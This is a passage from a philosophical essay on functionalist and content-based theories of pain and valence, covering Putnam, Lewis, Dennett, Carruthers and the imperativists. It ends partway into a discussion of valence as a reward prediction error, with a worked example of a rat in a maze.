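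Putnam described an organism as a "probabilistic automaton", a system with a set of states and a table of rules. For each state and each combination of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of every possible next state and movement. A cook's table might include two rules. If the cook is in state A and intense heat reaches the palm, there is a 95 per cent chance that the arm pulls back and the cook enters state B. If the cook is in state B and a cold tap is within reach, there is an 80 per cent chance that the hand goes under it. The table does not specify what state B consists of. It could be activity in nerve cells, and Putnam noted that even a creature with a soul could fit such a table.

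Putnam added requirements because everything fits some table. A creature that can feel pain must rank outcomes as better or worse and learn from experience. It must have sensors that normally signal damage or dangerous heat or pressure, and it must rank the inputs from them very low. It is in pain when, and only when, it receives such inputs. It must not divide into parts that each have the same kind of organisation, which stops a swarm of bees from counting as a single sufferer. Phantom limb pain is awkward for this proposal because it doesn't begin with a signal from any damage sensor.

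Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. That theory is true only if one such state occurs in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain, and in any alien that can feel pain, but never in a creature that can't. Putnam granted that this was possible, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes separately. But he thought it a very ambitious hypothesis, and brain-state theorists need the same to hold for every mental state. If hunger in an octopus differs physically from hunger in a mammal, their general theory fails.

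Putnam also argued that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it looked for water and stopped when it had drunk enough, so all the animals we call thirsty must share some organisation. This helps his case less than he suggests, because if we pick out thirsty animals by what they do, they will naturally behave alike, and we still don't know whether they all feel anything.

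### Writing down the role of a burn

David Lewis developed a way to define pain by its role without using any other mental words. It adapts a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised for scientific theories.

For the hand on the pan, we would first collect what everyone knows. Touching a hot pan typically causes pain. Pain typically interrupts what a person is doing and makes them want it to stop. Being told that cold water soothes burns typically makes a person believe it. Someone with that want and that belief will typically hold the burnt hand under a tap. We then join these sentences together and replace each mental term with a letter:

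*There are states x, y and z such that touching a hot pan typically causes x; x typically interrupts what the person is doing and causes y; being told that cold water soothes burns typically causes z; and y and z together typically cause the person to hold the hand under a cold tap.*

If T(x, y, z) stands for everything after "such that", then pain is the x for which there are some y and z that make T(x, y, z) true. Pain is whatever state occupies the first place in T, the want is whatever occupies the second, and the belief is whatever occupies the third. A full definition would need many more clauses, since pain also affects sleep, mood, memory and much else. As Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, the method removes the mental terms but keeps the terms for inputs and outputs, here the pan and the tap.

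Behaviourists had also tried to define pain without mental words, but they used only tendencies to behave. A medical mistake shows why inner states matter too. Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, recounts how some doctors in the 1940s mistook curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic. Their patients, mostly infants and small children, lay still during major surgery and afterwards complained of excruciating pain. The doctors did not believe them until a colleague underwent a test under curare and confirmed their account. The patients could not behave as if they were in pain, but they were in a state that dominated their attention, made them desperate for it to stop and left a memory.

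Lewis and Putnam disagreed about what pain is. Putnam identified it with the functional state, which a human and an octopus can share. Lewis thought it was whatever physical state plays the role, so it may be a different state in humans than in octopuses. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis calls mental states contingently identical to neural states, meaning that they are states of nerve cells but something else could have played their roles.

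### The madman and the Martian

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis tested theories of pain on two imaginary people. The first is a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He never groans, and he has no wish to prevent the pain or stop it. The second is a Martian who reacts to injury just as we do but has fluid and valves in place of nerve cells. When someone pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet inflate.

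Lewis was confident that both the madman and the Martian could be in pain. *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) explains why neither of the usual theories allows both. If being in pain is being in a state that has the role of pain, the madman is not in pain, and if pain is a particular state of human nerves, the Martian is not.

Lewis's solution was to define pain for a whole population. A state is pain for humans if it typically plays the role of pain in humans, and a person is in pain if they are in that state, whatever it does in them. The madman is in pain because his brain is in the state that makes other people groan. The Martian is in pain because his cavities are inflated, and that state plays the role of pain in Martians.

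It follows that whether someone is in pain depends partly on other people. Lewis gave the example of a small group of humans in whom two states have swapped roles, so that the state that is pain in everyone else works as thirst in them. When a man in this group is in that state, he counts as being in pain if we compare him with humanity as a whole, but as thirsty if we compare him with his own group. Lewis accepted that there might be no answer as to which he is. But the man himself would surely notice the difference between pain and thirst. And if an epidemic then killed everyone outside the group, its members would become the norm and their state would count as thirst, although nothing inside them had changed. If they had been in pain before, other people's deaths would have ended it. Lewis could avoid this by counting everyone who has ever lived, but whether a person is in pain would still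 depend on how other people's brains work.

Edward Elliott's *Of mice and madmen* argues that the problem goes much further. Lewis's definitions fix what is typical in a population, and reassigning one person's states doesn't change that. We could therefore interpret anyone as being in pain or in pleasure, or as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. Elliott does not present this as a reason to abandon Lewis's approach. Lewis would reply that the madman must share a physical state with other people, which rules out most arbitrary reassignments. But that reply depends on a principled way of saying when two different brains are in the same state.

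The madman is a further problem because Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, holds that pain is a feeling and that being pain is the same as feeling painful. The madman's state must therefore hurt, even though he has no inclination to stop it. It seems better to deny that he is in pain, because our only evidence for it is the story's description, whereas the Martian would give us the same evidence that other people do.

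In the postscript, Lewis also responds to the charge that functionalism leaves out what pain is like. He discusses someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the salty Australian spread, and could not learn what it tastes like from any amount of science. He argues that this person lacks abilities, not information. They can't recognise the taste, imagine it, or predict whether they would want a second helping. He compares us to a machine that stores descriptions of patterns but can recognise a pattern only after being shown it. The machine's inability to recognise a pattern from a description doesn't show that the description is incomplete. On this view, someone who has never been burnt would also lack abilities rather than information. Lewis's reply explains why reading about burns is no substitute for having one, but not why the state that people learn to recognise is unpleasant.

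### Roles from common sense and roles from science

Lewis took the role of pain from everyday knowledge, while Putnam expected psychology to discover it. Aydede and Fulkerson (2019), in *Reasons and Theories of Sensory Affect*, apply this distinction to unpleasantness. Some philosophers try to work out what unpleasantness is from the concept alone, and may argue, for example, that it is contradictory to call a pain painful if the person neither dislikes it nor feels moved by it. Aydede and Fulkerson think we should study real pains and pleasures to find out what underlies them. They defend psychofunctionalism, the view that unpleasantness is whatever causal and computational role science finds unpleasant experiences to have.

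The two methods can produce quite different roles. Dennett reports that patients who receive morphine before surgery tend to feel no pain afterwards, while those who receive it once the pain has begun often say that they still feel it but no longer mind. Common sense would not lead us to expect this difference. Dennett suggests that early signals prepare the brain to interpret later ones as pain, and that morphine cannot quickly undo this. A role based on science could include such a process, but the more details it takes from human brains, the fewer other creatures will fit it.

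### Which part of the role is unpleasant

A headache, a sunburn and a bout of nausea are all unpleasant, but it is hard to find any quality they share. Many philosophers conclude that the common element is the person's attitude to them. On this desire-based account, a sensation is unpleasant because the person having it wants, for its own sake, not to be having it. The condition "for its own sake" excludes cases such as someone who is fasting and wishes the smell of fresh bread would go away. The smell is still delicious, and they object to it only because it tempts them.

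The desire-based account seems to reverse the order of explanation. A patient who is asked why she wants her toothache to stop will say that it hurts. If hurting consists in her wanting it to stop, her answer gives no reason. Aydede (2017), in *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure*, holds that we ordinarily understand such feelings as justifying what we do about them. Some defenders of the account, such as Derek Parfit, therefore appeal to a basic liking or disliking that doesn't respond to reasons. This avoids the circularity, but "disliking a sensation" is then very close to "finding it unpleasant". Few people doubt that colic hurts newborn babies, yet it is also doubtful whether they can have desires about their own sensations.

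A simpler proposal is that unpleasantness is a push to act. Pain drives an animal to pull away, guard the wound or try something else, and none of this requires a thought about the pain. But unfelt spinal reflexes also push the body to act, so to count as unpleasantness, the push would have to reach the systems that choose between actions. Pleasure can also remain when most of the motivation to act is gone. *Sensory versus Core Affect* (Aydede, 2018) describes rats that had lost their dopamine. They could still move but starved beside freely available food. When experimenters fed them, their faces still showed the usual signs of enjoying the taste. Facial movements are indirect evidence of enjoyment, but they are a reason not to treat pleasantness and motivation as the same thing.

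Aydede's own view is that pleasantness is a way of having a sensation. He compares it to a limp, which is a way of walking and cannot occur without walking. Similarly, the pleasure of tasting a melon is a modification of its sweet taste, not a second sensation alongside it. Aydede leaves it to scientists to find out what the modification consists of, but he expects it to be a functional role in how the brain processes sensory information. For the person having the experience, this amounts to a kind of desire built into the sensation, without any separate thought about it.

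If wanting is a separate process, the modification could still help produce it. Aydede raises the possibility that valence works as a teaching signal that leads an animal to want the things that produced it. This fits the way a single burn can make someone careful for years. One objection is that a dying person's pain comes too late for learning. Functionalists can answer that a state has its role because of what it typically does, just as a smoke alarm in an empty house is still an alarm.

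Of these proposals, Aydede's fits the evidence best. It allows for feelings in babies and in animals that have no thoughts about their sensations, and for the separation of liking from wanting. It is also the least specific, because "a certain way of processing sensations" explains little until someone describes the processing. Aydede accepts that even a complete account of the brain circuits would probably leave an explanatory gap between the circuits and the feeling.

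### Thermostats and octopuses

When a room gets too cold, a thermostat enters a state that keeps the heating on until the room warms up. If pain is any state that arises when something leaves its safe range and that causes a correction, then thermostats feel pain, and so does whatever part of the brainstem corrects a drop in blood pressure.

Putnam's requirements exclude the thermostat, which neither ranks outcomes nor learns. But a robot vacuum cleaner with collision sensors would probably meet them if it ranked collisions as the worst outcome and learned to avoid the table leg, and hardly anyone believes that bumping into the table hurts it. Block imagined a larger system, in which a billion people in China each do the job of one nerve cell, passing signals by radio and controlling an artificial body. For an hour, the system has the same organisation as a person. Block doubted that it would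 feel anything, and most people share his doubt. This doubt is weak evidence, though, because nerve cells don't look as if they could produce a feeling either.

Bishop's *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (2009) develops an argument that Putnam published in 1988, after turning against functionalism. A rock passes through a long series of physical states as it warms and cools. If we had a record of the steps a computer went through while running a program, we could pair each step with a state of the rock. If running the program were enough for pain, the rock would be in pain too. Functionalists usually reply that the rock matches only that one run of the program. With a different input, the computer would have gone through different steps, but the rock's states would have been the same. This reply excludes the rock but not the vacuum cleaner, which does respond differently to different inputs.

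We could make the role more demanding by requiring that pain cause beliefs about injury, a desire for the sensation to stop, and complaints to other people. This would exclude the vacuum cleaner, but also newborn babies and probably octopuses, which Putnam thought "certainly feel pain". A scientific role that mentioned the human cortex would exclude octopuses too, along with the Martian. Block found the same difficulty in describing the inputs and outputs. A role that mentions hands and taps leaves out creatures without hands, but one that mentions only "inputs" and "outputs" might include a national economy.

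Functionalists can look for a role between these extremes, and the right one may be there. The role might require a state to compete with other needs, change an animal's choices in unfamiliar situations and make it willing to give up something it values for relief. That would exclude thermostats and might include octopuses. But the choice of role is hard to justify. If we adjust it until it gives the answers we already believe about octopuses and vacuum cleaners, we can't learn anything new from it about crabs or insects. Functionalism may still be true, but we can't yet use it to settle the cases where we most need help.

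### Dennett's inconsistent concept

Dennett imagined an engineer who tries to prove a sceptic wrong by building a robot that feels pain. The engineer starts with a program that predicts what people do when, for example, an anvil falls on their foot. The sceptic objects that the program only describes pain, just as a computer model of a hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. The engineer then connects the program to a body that trembles, whimpers and says where it hurts, but the sceptic says the pain is still missing.

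To find out what might be missing, Dennett drew a flow chart of human pain from the science of the time. Signals pass through Melzack and Wall's gate and then split between an older, lower path through the brain, which produces most of the aversion, and a newer path to the cortex, which identifies and locates the pain. Both affect boxes for belief and desire, and pain also disrupts reasoning. The chart has no box for pain itself. Dennett argued that adding one wouldn't help, because a box that merely passed signals along would duplicate what was already there, and if the box held a little man being beaten with chains, the pain would be his and not ours.

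Each arrow on the chart is a causal connection that could break. Someone might be able to locate a pain but not mind it, or the reverse. We then have to decide which effects are essential to pain, and Dennett thought that our ordinary beliefs give contradictory answers. One belief is that anyone who believes they are in pain is in pain. Another is that pain is always awful. Together they imply that anyone who believes they are in pain is undergoing something awful. Yet patients on morphine sincerely say that they have intense pain and that it isn't awful. Denying that these patients believe what they say would mean accepting that people can't tell what they themselves believe.

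Dennett concluded that no true theory could fit the ordinary concept of pain. A robot would have to satisfy such a theory to feel pain, so no robot could feel it, but by the same reasoning no human could either, which is absurd. He therefore recommended redefining pain as whatever state brain scientists find normally produces pain's usual effects, even if we are sometimes wrong about having it and it is sometimes not awful. A robot could in principle have such a state, and Dennett thought that thoughtful people would not kick a robot that did.

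Other evidence suggests that the everyday concept is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two conflicting strands in it, pain as something in a body part and pain as an experience. *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power*, a preliminary study, suggests that people differ in how far they think of pain as belonging to the mind or to the body. But a concept can be mixed without being contradictory. Dennett's contradiction depends on the claim that we can never be wrong about our pains, which many philosophers, including Aydede, reject. It also depends on using one word for both the sensation and its unpleasantness. The patients on morphine are no longer a puzzle if we ask instead whether their state feels bad, because they say it doesn't. The argument is therefore a good reason to stop treating pain as a single thing, but not a reason to think that machines in particular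 can't feel it.

### Which part of the role asymbolia removes

Patients with pain asymbolia appear at first to refute functionalism, because they seem to have pain without much of its usual role. Lewis could treat them as real cases of the madman he imagined, whose state counts as pain because of what it does in other people. But he would have to say that the state feels painful to them, which is hard to reconcile with their reports.

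A better reply is to give the sensation and its unpleasantness separate roles. The sensation lets a person notice a stimulus and report its location and strength. The unpleasantness makes them want it to stop and do something about it. These patients lack most of the effects in the second role, and they say the unpleasantness is missing too, as a functionalist about valence should expect. Their heart rate and sweating still rose, so those effects are not enough to make a sensation unpleasant.

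Dennett suggested how to check reports like these. Suppose that after a treatment, one patient says the dentist's drill hurts as much as ever but is now easy to stand, while another says it hurts less. If the brain processes that normally track the reported intensity of pain are unchanged, and only their effects on goals and actions are weaker, that supports the first description. If the signals are weaker from the start, that seems to support the second. He warned against reading too much into such a match, because a person walking away casts a smaller image on the eye without appearing to shrink.

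Nobody has done such a check on a patient with asymbolia. We also can't tell from the condition which part of the second role matters, because the patients lost the wish for the pain to stop and the push to escape it together, and the way their brains processed the sensation may have changed too. They also ignored threats that involved no pain, and it is still uncertain how many of them felt pain at all.

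## Valence as what a signal says: judgements of value or commands

*Painful reasons*, a paper on theories of pain, raises the same objection to functionalism as Mørch, which is that a burn makes us pull away because it hurts. Some philosophers try to explain the hurt by the experience's content, meaning what the experience represents or directs someone to do. In their view, a burn and a neutral touch are both signals from the skin, but only the burn has content that makes it feel bad.

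"The door is closed" describes a situation and can be true or false, whereas "Close the door!" is an order, which can be obeyed or ignored but is neither true nor false. Seeing a red ball is like the description, because it can be accurate or mistaken, while the instruction the brain sends to the arm muscles is like the order. A philosopher who calls pain a command means that its job is to get something done, not that the body literally speaks.

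Philosophers who treat pain as perception have usually taken its content to be purely descriptive. *Pain and representation* gives the general form of this content as *there is a disturbance of a certain kind at a certain place*, which for the hot pan would be *there is heat damage in the palm*. This may explain why the burn seems to be in the hand, but not why it feels bad, since a doctor can see the same damage without discomfort. Later theories therefore add a judgement of value or a command, but differ on whether this addition is about the hand or the experience itself.

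### Rival claims about a burnt hand

Evaluativists add a judgement of value. For Brian Cutter and Michael Tye, the content of the burn pain is *there is damage in my palm, and it is bad for me to this degree*. Carruthers extended the idea to all pleasant and unpleasant states in *Valence and Value* (2018). In *On Valence* (2023), he explains that the value is adaptive value, which is roughly how far something tends to help or harm survival and reproduction. A baby or a mouse could represent damage as harmful to some degree without any concept of badness, much as many animals can see that one group of objects is larger than another without being able to count.

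World-directed imperativists add a command about the body. For Manolo Martínez, the burn is unpleasant because its content includes *get less of this damage in the hand!* In *Imperativism*, Klein describes pain as a command to protect a particular body part in a particular way and with a particular urgency, such as *keep this hand away from that pan, now!* This view accounts well for pains that don't match any injury. Klein argues that a phantom pain is misleading rather than false, as "Close the door!" would be in a room with no door. Similarly, on this view a headache is a command to protect the head, even if protecting it does no good.

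But Klein offers this as a theory of pain and not of its unpleasantness. "I have no theory of suffering," he writes in *What the Body Commands*. The book does sketch one possibility, which is that a pain becomes unpleasant when a second command targets the sensation: *don't have that sensation!*

Reflexive imperativists think this command is part of the experience it targets. Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me! Reflexive imperativism about affective phenomenal character*, proposed that the experience of a burn feels bad because its content includes *less of this experience!*, while that of a warm bath feels good because its content includes *more of this experience!* They shorten these to "Less of me!" and "More of me!", where "me" refers to a kind of experience rather than a single episode.

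Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, combines a description with a command about the world. For the burn, the description is *my hand is damaged* and the command is *see to it that your hand isn't damaged, by protecting it!* The command has authority because it serves a background concern, here a standing drive to avoid bodily harm. Kauppinen uses this to explain pain asymbolia. If the patients no longer care about their bodies, the command has no authority over them, so the pain isn't unpleasant. The theory also explains why some burns are worse than others. An order to hold a position no matter what is lost is stronger than an order to hold it even if some lives are lost. The command in a bad burn likewise requires us to give up more of what we value than the command in a mild one does.

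### Moods, grief and the sight of a wound

These theories grew out of work on bodily pain, so it is fair to test them on other feelings. Grief suits evaluativism, because it can represent a death as a terrible loss. Grief is harder to explain if feelings are commands to change the world, because nobody can bring the dead back. Kauppinen replies that a command can remain in force when we cannot comply with it, and that being unable to comply does not make us feel any better.

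Every theory that explains valence by reference to the world has difficulty with moods, because someone may wake up miserable about nothing in particular. Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *Loopy Regulations*, conclude that this misery can't be a judgement or a command about anything in the world, and they analyse it as a command about itself, "Less of me!" Carruthers answers that depression does concern the world, which seems flat and colourless to the depressed person. On this account, the person looks at a blue sky, feels no joy, and then feels bad about feeling none. This fits some depressions well, but it makes the unpleasantness depend on noticing that something is missing, and a bad mood can be unpleasant before the person notices that.

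The two reflexive imperativists also cited the man who, after a stroke, disliked laser pulses he could not describe, as evidence that unpleasantness can be about nothing. Carruthers points out that their quotation left out a phrase in which the man placed the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder". The man apparently felt something bad happening in his arm, even if he couldn't say what.

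Barlassina and Hayward also imagine two doctors, an expert and a novice, looking at a severe injury. Both see it as bad, but only the novice finds the sight unpleasant. Carruthers replies that the expert judges the injury to be bad in thought, while the automatic reaction that produces disgust has faded as the expert got used to such sights. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, adds a general and a saint whom villagers are cheering. Both are proud, but the saint, who believes in humility, finds the pride unpleasant. Carruthers says the saint's deeds seem good to the saint and the pride seems bad. Barlassina had anticipated this reply and objected that the saint should then feel pleasure and displeasure together, but in the story the saint feels no pleasure.

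A real saint might well have mixed feelings, so the example depends heavily on how Barlassina tells it. Each side can also fit its theory to almost any case. Evaluativists can say the person is evaluating something else, and reflexive imperativists can add the command "Less of me!" to any unpleasant experience. Imaginary cases are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute.

### Acting on a judgement one knows to be false

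Someone who bites into a very hot pepper may gulp down milk while knowing that the pepper has done no damage. Barlassina and Hayward think this refutes evaluativism. If the burning were unpleasant because it represented bad damage in the mouth, knowing that there was no damage should stop the person from acting on it. Bain has compared such cases to a straight stick that looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Barlassina and Hayward accept that the false appearance would persist, but ask why the person still acts on it. Treating the unpleasantness as a command, "Less of this sensation!", avoids the problem, because a command can't be false and facts about the mouth don't count against it.

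The argument assumes that people reliably discount appearances they know to be false, but they often don't. Visitors on a glass floor high above a street may back away even though they know it will hold them. An evaluation can evidently influence what people do even when they reject it.

Cases in which behaviour doesn't match liking are a greater problem, but mainly for world-directed imperativism. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, makes rats eat more, although Barlassina and Hayward report that the rats find the food unpleasant. If an unpleasant taste were a command to get less of the food, the rats should eat less. Carruthers can explain the result because, on his account, the brain's appraisal of food produces an urge to eat separately from the food's pleasantness. The stimulation could strengthen the urge without improving the taste.

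### Choosing by imagining outcomes

Someone who can't decide between pizza and pasta may imagine each, feel some degree of pleasantness each time, and order whichever feels more pleasant. Carruthers and Barlassina agree on these steps but disagree about what the person is comparing. For Carruthers, the pleasantness represents the imagined dish as good, so the person is comparing the values of the two dishes. Barlassina holds that the person imagines tasting each dish, that each imagined taste carries a command for more of itself, and that the stronger command determines the choice.

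Barlassina cites evidence that this kind of forecasting uses a brain network that also supports remembering past experiences, and that people's present hunger biases their choices about what to eat later. Carruthers replies that evaluativists also expect people to use sensory images when they imagine. A person who imagines a bear fears the bear, not the experience of seeing it. The evidence therefore fits either theory.

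Reflexive imperativism has an extra difficulty here, because if an imagined taste commands more of that kind of experience, a hungry person could comply by continuing to imagine it. Barlassina answers that the brain's decision system treats imagined and real tastes as the same kind of experience, but only placing an order settles the question of what to order. This works, but the aim of getting real food then comes from the question and not from the pleasure. Evaluativists don't need this extra step, because on their view the pizza itself seems good, and a person can't get a pizza by imagining it.

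People also make choices whose results they will never experience. Carruthers mentions people who die for a revolution because the world after it seems better to them than surviving without it. Barlassina replies that people who make extreme sacrifices often feel at one with their group, and so can imagine enjoying its survival as if it were their own. He cites research that found this feeling among insurgents and religious fundamentalists. But a dying woman who leaves money to a grandchild needn't feel at one with the grandchild or imagine enjoying the money. If feelings guide her choice, they seem to be about the grandchild's future.

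Carruthers warns that if feelings drive every decision and are commands about experience, people only ever act to get certain experiences for themselves. Barlassina avoids this conclusion by holding that most motives don't come from feelings. Kauppinen also doubts that we usually choose by comparing how pleasant the options seem, since we rely on plans, commitments and beliefs about what is right.

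### Why anyone takes a painkiller

A painful burn on the hand gives a person reason to protect the hand and also to take a painkiller. World-directed theories can easily explain the reason to protect it, because on these theories the pain represents the damage as bad or commands the person to reduce it. But if the pain's unpleasantness is only a signal about the damage, taking a painkiller seems unreasonable, because it removes the signal and leaves the damage much as it was.

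Bain answers that unpleasant experiences are themselves bad for us, and that we have a standing desire to avoid what is bad for us. Barlassina and Hayward object that representing something as bad isn't generally bad for anyone. The belief that it would be terrible to jump off a cliff is very useful, and nobody wants a pill to remove it. Bain thinks we encounter badness in a special way when we experience it. But then the explanation depends partly on how we encounter the badness, when it was supposed to depend only on the content.

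Martínez answers the same objection by saying that some commands turn into a kind of spam. Once a person has done everything possible for an injury, the pain keeps demanding attention to no purpose, and people tend to avoid insistent demands they can't satisfy. Barlassina and Hayward reply that we want relief immediately, while there is still plenty to do for the injury. Martínez could count any insistent command as spam, but intense pleasures are insistent too, and people don't usually want those to stop.

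Reflexive imperativism directly explains why people take painkillers, since taking one is an effective way to obey "Less of me!" This is its greatest advantage over the world-directed theories. It is less clear that the command gives the person an intelligible reason to obey it. A notice that reads "Take this notice down" doesn't give anyone a reason to take it down. Barlassina and Hayward reject the desire-based account of unpleasantness because it leaves the desire to be rid of a pain unexplained, but their own command seems equally unexplained. Replying that the command hurts would be circular, because the command was meant to explain why pain hurts.

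Kauppinen denies that unpleasant feelings always motivate us to remove them. A grieving person mainly wants the dead to come back, not a "grief-killer". Someone who meets a bear runs away, even if a pill could remove the fear more easily. Barlassina's account of thirst gives reflexive imperativists a good answer to the bear case. On this account, unpleasant thirst has two contents, *drink water!* and "Less of me!", and drinking satisfies both. Running from the bear likewise makes the person safer and less afraid, while the pill only removes the fear.

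Grief is a harder case, because many people would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to a death. But they may refuse because taking it would seem disloyal, and they might still want the grief to hurt less.

Kauppinen explains why people take painkillers by saying that they are displeased about being in pain. This second displeasure has its own content, *I am having an unpleasant experience*, and its own command to end the experience. This is plausible for an adult with a chronic headache but less so for a newborn with colic, who poses the same problem for the desire-based account. The simplest way to explain why people use both cold water and painkillers for a burn is to give the pain one content about the hand and another about the experience, which reflexive imperativism allows.

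### Why pleasure keeps itself going

Barlassina and Hayward say that feelings form loops. Eating a brownie causes pleasure, the pleasure makes the person take another bite, and the bite causes more pleasure. Pain forms the opposite kind of loop, leading to actions that reduce it. On a world-directed theory, the pleasure makes the person want more brownie, and further pleasure follows only because brownies happen to cause it. On the reflexive theory, the person aims at the pleasure and eats as a means to it. Barlassina and Hayward suggest that this is why someone with enough self-control eats slowly to get the most pleasure from each bite.

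For most mouthfuls, the two theories predict the same behaviour. Kauppinen can also explain savouring, because on his account a pleasure's content includes a command to attend to what is pleasant about the taste. Any theory also has to explain what ends the loop, since otherwise the person would keep eating until the brownies ran out. Food normally becomes less pleasant as hunger fades, which suggests that pleasantness depends on what the body needs. This is roughly what Carruthers means when he says that pleasantness represents adaptive value.

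### Carruthers's case against commands

Carruthers argues that whatever else valence does, it must represent value. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings usefully guide choice and learning because they vary with what is good or bad for the animal. Someone who vomits after eating a chicken salad may be unable to face chicken for weeks, because the brain now gives it a low value. An imperativist could say that the brain has instead stored a command to avoid the experience of eating chicken. Carruthers thinks that positing a command adds nothing, since the change in value already explains the behaviour. At most, he says, valence could be a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, Ruth Millikan's term for a state that both describes and directs, but imperativists would still need to show that valence directs at all.

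He also argues that valence involves the wrong brain areas to be a command. It mostly involves the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, and its connections with areas such as the striatum, amygdala and insula. If valence were an instruction to do something, it should depend mainly on areas that prepare actions or keep goals in mind, such as the premotor cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

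His last argument is about attention. A gruesome accident can hold people's gaze because it is so horrible. If the unpleasantness were the command "Less of me!", they should look away. Evaluativists can say that bad things attract attention because they are important to know about.

The argument from attention is weak, because people watching horror films also cover their eyes. An imperativist could say that the brain's appraisal of a horrible scene draws attention to it and separately makes it unpleasant. Carruthers already accepts that appraisals can produce urges to act in the same way.

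Martínez and Barlassina (2026) answer the argument about the brain in *The informational profile of valence*. The command "Get less of this!" doesn't specify any movement, so they see no reason to expect it in an area that plans movements. It isn't an intention either, since an exhausted marathon runner feels a strong command to get less of this but still intends to finish. This is a fair reply, although it makes it harder to say where in the brain to look for such commands.

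### The argument from the information that valence carries

Martínez and Barlassina also question whether valence represents value at all. They treat a mental state as a signal between a source, usually the world, and a destination, usually behaviour. The state is descriptive if it carries more information about the world, and a command if it carries more about behaviour. If it carries as much about both, it is both. Seeing a tree, for example, is descriptive because it reduces uncertainty about the tree but not about what the viewer will do next. They add that a state nearer to the senses in processing is more likely to be descriptive, and one nearer to action is more likely to be a command. They present both principles as rules of thumb.

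Their main example is a 1976 study by G. D. Mower, in which people rated how pleasant warm or cool stimuli felt. A cool stimulus is pleasant to someone who is too hot and unpleasant to someone who is too cold, so the rating alone carries almost no information about the temperature of the stimulus or the body. But other research shows that the pleasantness of warmth and cold strongly affects what people do to warm up or cool down.

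Information theory provides a way to measure this. The information that valence V carries about something else, X, is

I(V; X) = H(X) − H(X | V)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X | V) is the uncertainty that remains once we know V. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit of uncertainty. Suppose that a person is equally likely to be too hot or too cold, that the water in a bath is equally likely to be warm or cool, and that it feels pleasant only when it corrects the person's temperature. Knowing that the water feels pleasant leaves it equally likely to be warm or cool, so valence carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the water. If people always stay in pleasant water and get out of unpleasant water, valence carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about their behaviour.

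The argument needs this imbalance, but the imbalance depends on the choice of X. If X is whether the water is bringing the body closer to a safe temperature, valence carries one bit about that too. Martínez and Barlassina anticipate this kind of reply and object that evaluativists would have to treat an arbitrary either-or (a cold body and warm water, or a hot body and cool water) as a single property. But bringing the body closer to a safe temperature is a single, non-arbitrary effect that matters to survival, and it is a good example of adaptive value.

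Their account of decisions has a similar weakness. They imagine someone choosing between an apple and a glass of water. The apple seems more pleasant to a hungry person and the water to a thirsty one, so we can predict the choice from pleasantness but learn little about the apple. Pleasantness also depends on the person's patience and willingness to take risks, so it is an imperfect guide to what is good for them. But the example of the marathon runner shows that it is an imperfect guide to behaviour too.

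The bath example suggests, by Martínez and Barlassina's own rule, that valence both describes and commands. The information argument also can't explain why people take painkillers, because it doesn't establish whether the commands are about the world or the experience.

### Judgements and commands that nobody feels

All these theories explain a state's unpleasantness by its content, but a state can have the same sort of content without being felt. Carruthers accepts that this is true of representations of value. In his example, someone is proofreading when the word "island" stirs an unconscious memory of a Caribbean holiday. The brain represents the memory as good, which draws enough attention to the memory to make it conscious. The thirsty people who drank more after seeing happy faces too briefly to notice them may also have been responding to an unfelt judgement of value.

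Unfelt commands are even more common. Barlassina notes that his brain issues a stream of motor commands while he types, and that these have nothing to do with how he feels. The brainstem's signals to the heart would also count as commands by Martínez and Barlassina's test, because they carry so much information about what the heart will do next. Even a command about the signal itself needn't be felt. A car's seat-belt chime is meant to get the driver to make it stop, but nobody thinks the car is suffering.

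A defender can reply that these theories are only about conscious experiences. They assume that the burn is felt and explain what makes it bad. That is a reasonable aim, but Barlassina and Hayward hope for more. They suggest that if how an experience feels depends on its content, then explaining content scientifically would help solve the hard problem of consciousness. This would work only if having the right content were enough to make a state felt, and the unfelt judgements and commands suggest that it isn't.

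Something else would then have to distinguish a felt "this is bad" or "less of this!" from an unfelt one. It might be the state's effect on the rest of the mind or, according to higher-order theories, another state that represents it. Evaluativists or imperativists could still be right about why a burn feels bad and a warm bath feels good, but they would not have explained why either is felt.

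## Valence as a single computed quantity

If pleasantness represents how good something is, as Carruthers holds, the brain has to compute that value. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how animals and machines improve by trial and error, exactly defines some quantities the brain might compute. Several authors have proposed that how good or bad an experience feels is a single quantity of this kind. With an exact definition, we can calculate what the proposal implies for particular pains and pleasures.

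### The reward prediction error

The best-known candidate is the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than a system forecast. Its usual formula is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the system has just left, and s′ is the one it has just entered. The reward r is a number that represents how good or bad the change was, positive for food and negative for a shock. V(s) is the system's forecast in s of all the reward still to come, and V(s′) is its new forecast in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

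Suppose γ is 0.9 and a rat has learned that the left arm of a maze leads to food worth 10. Its forecast is 10 in the corridor just before the food, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the fork one step earlier. When the rat turns left, it receives nothing, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. If it then finds the usual food, with nothing more to come, δ = 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 again. Everything went as forecast, so there is nothing to learn. But if the food is a smaller piece worth 4, δ = 4 + 0 − 10 = −6, so the error is negative even though the rat has gained food.

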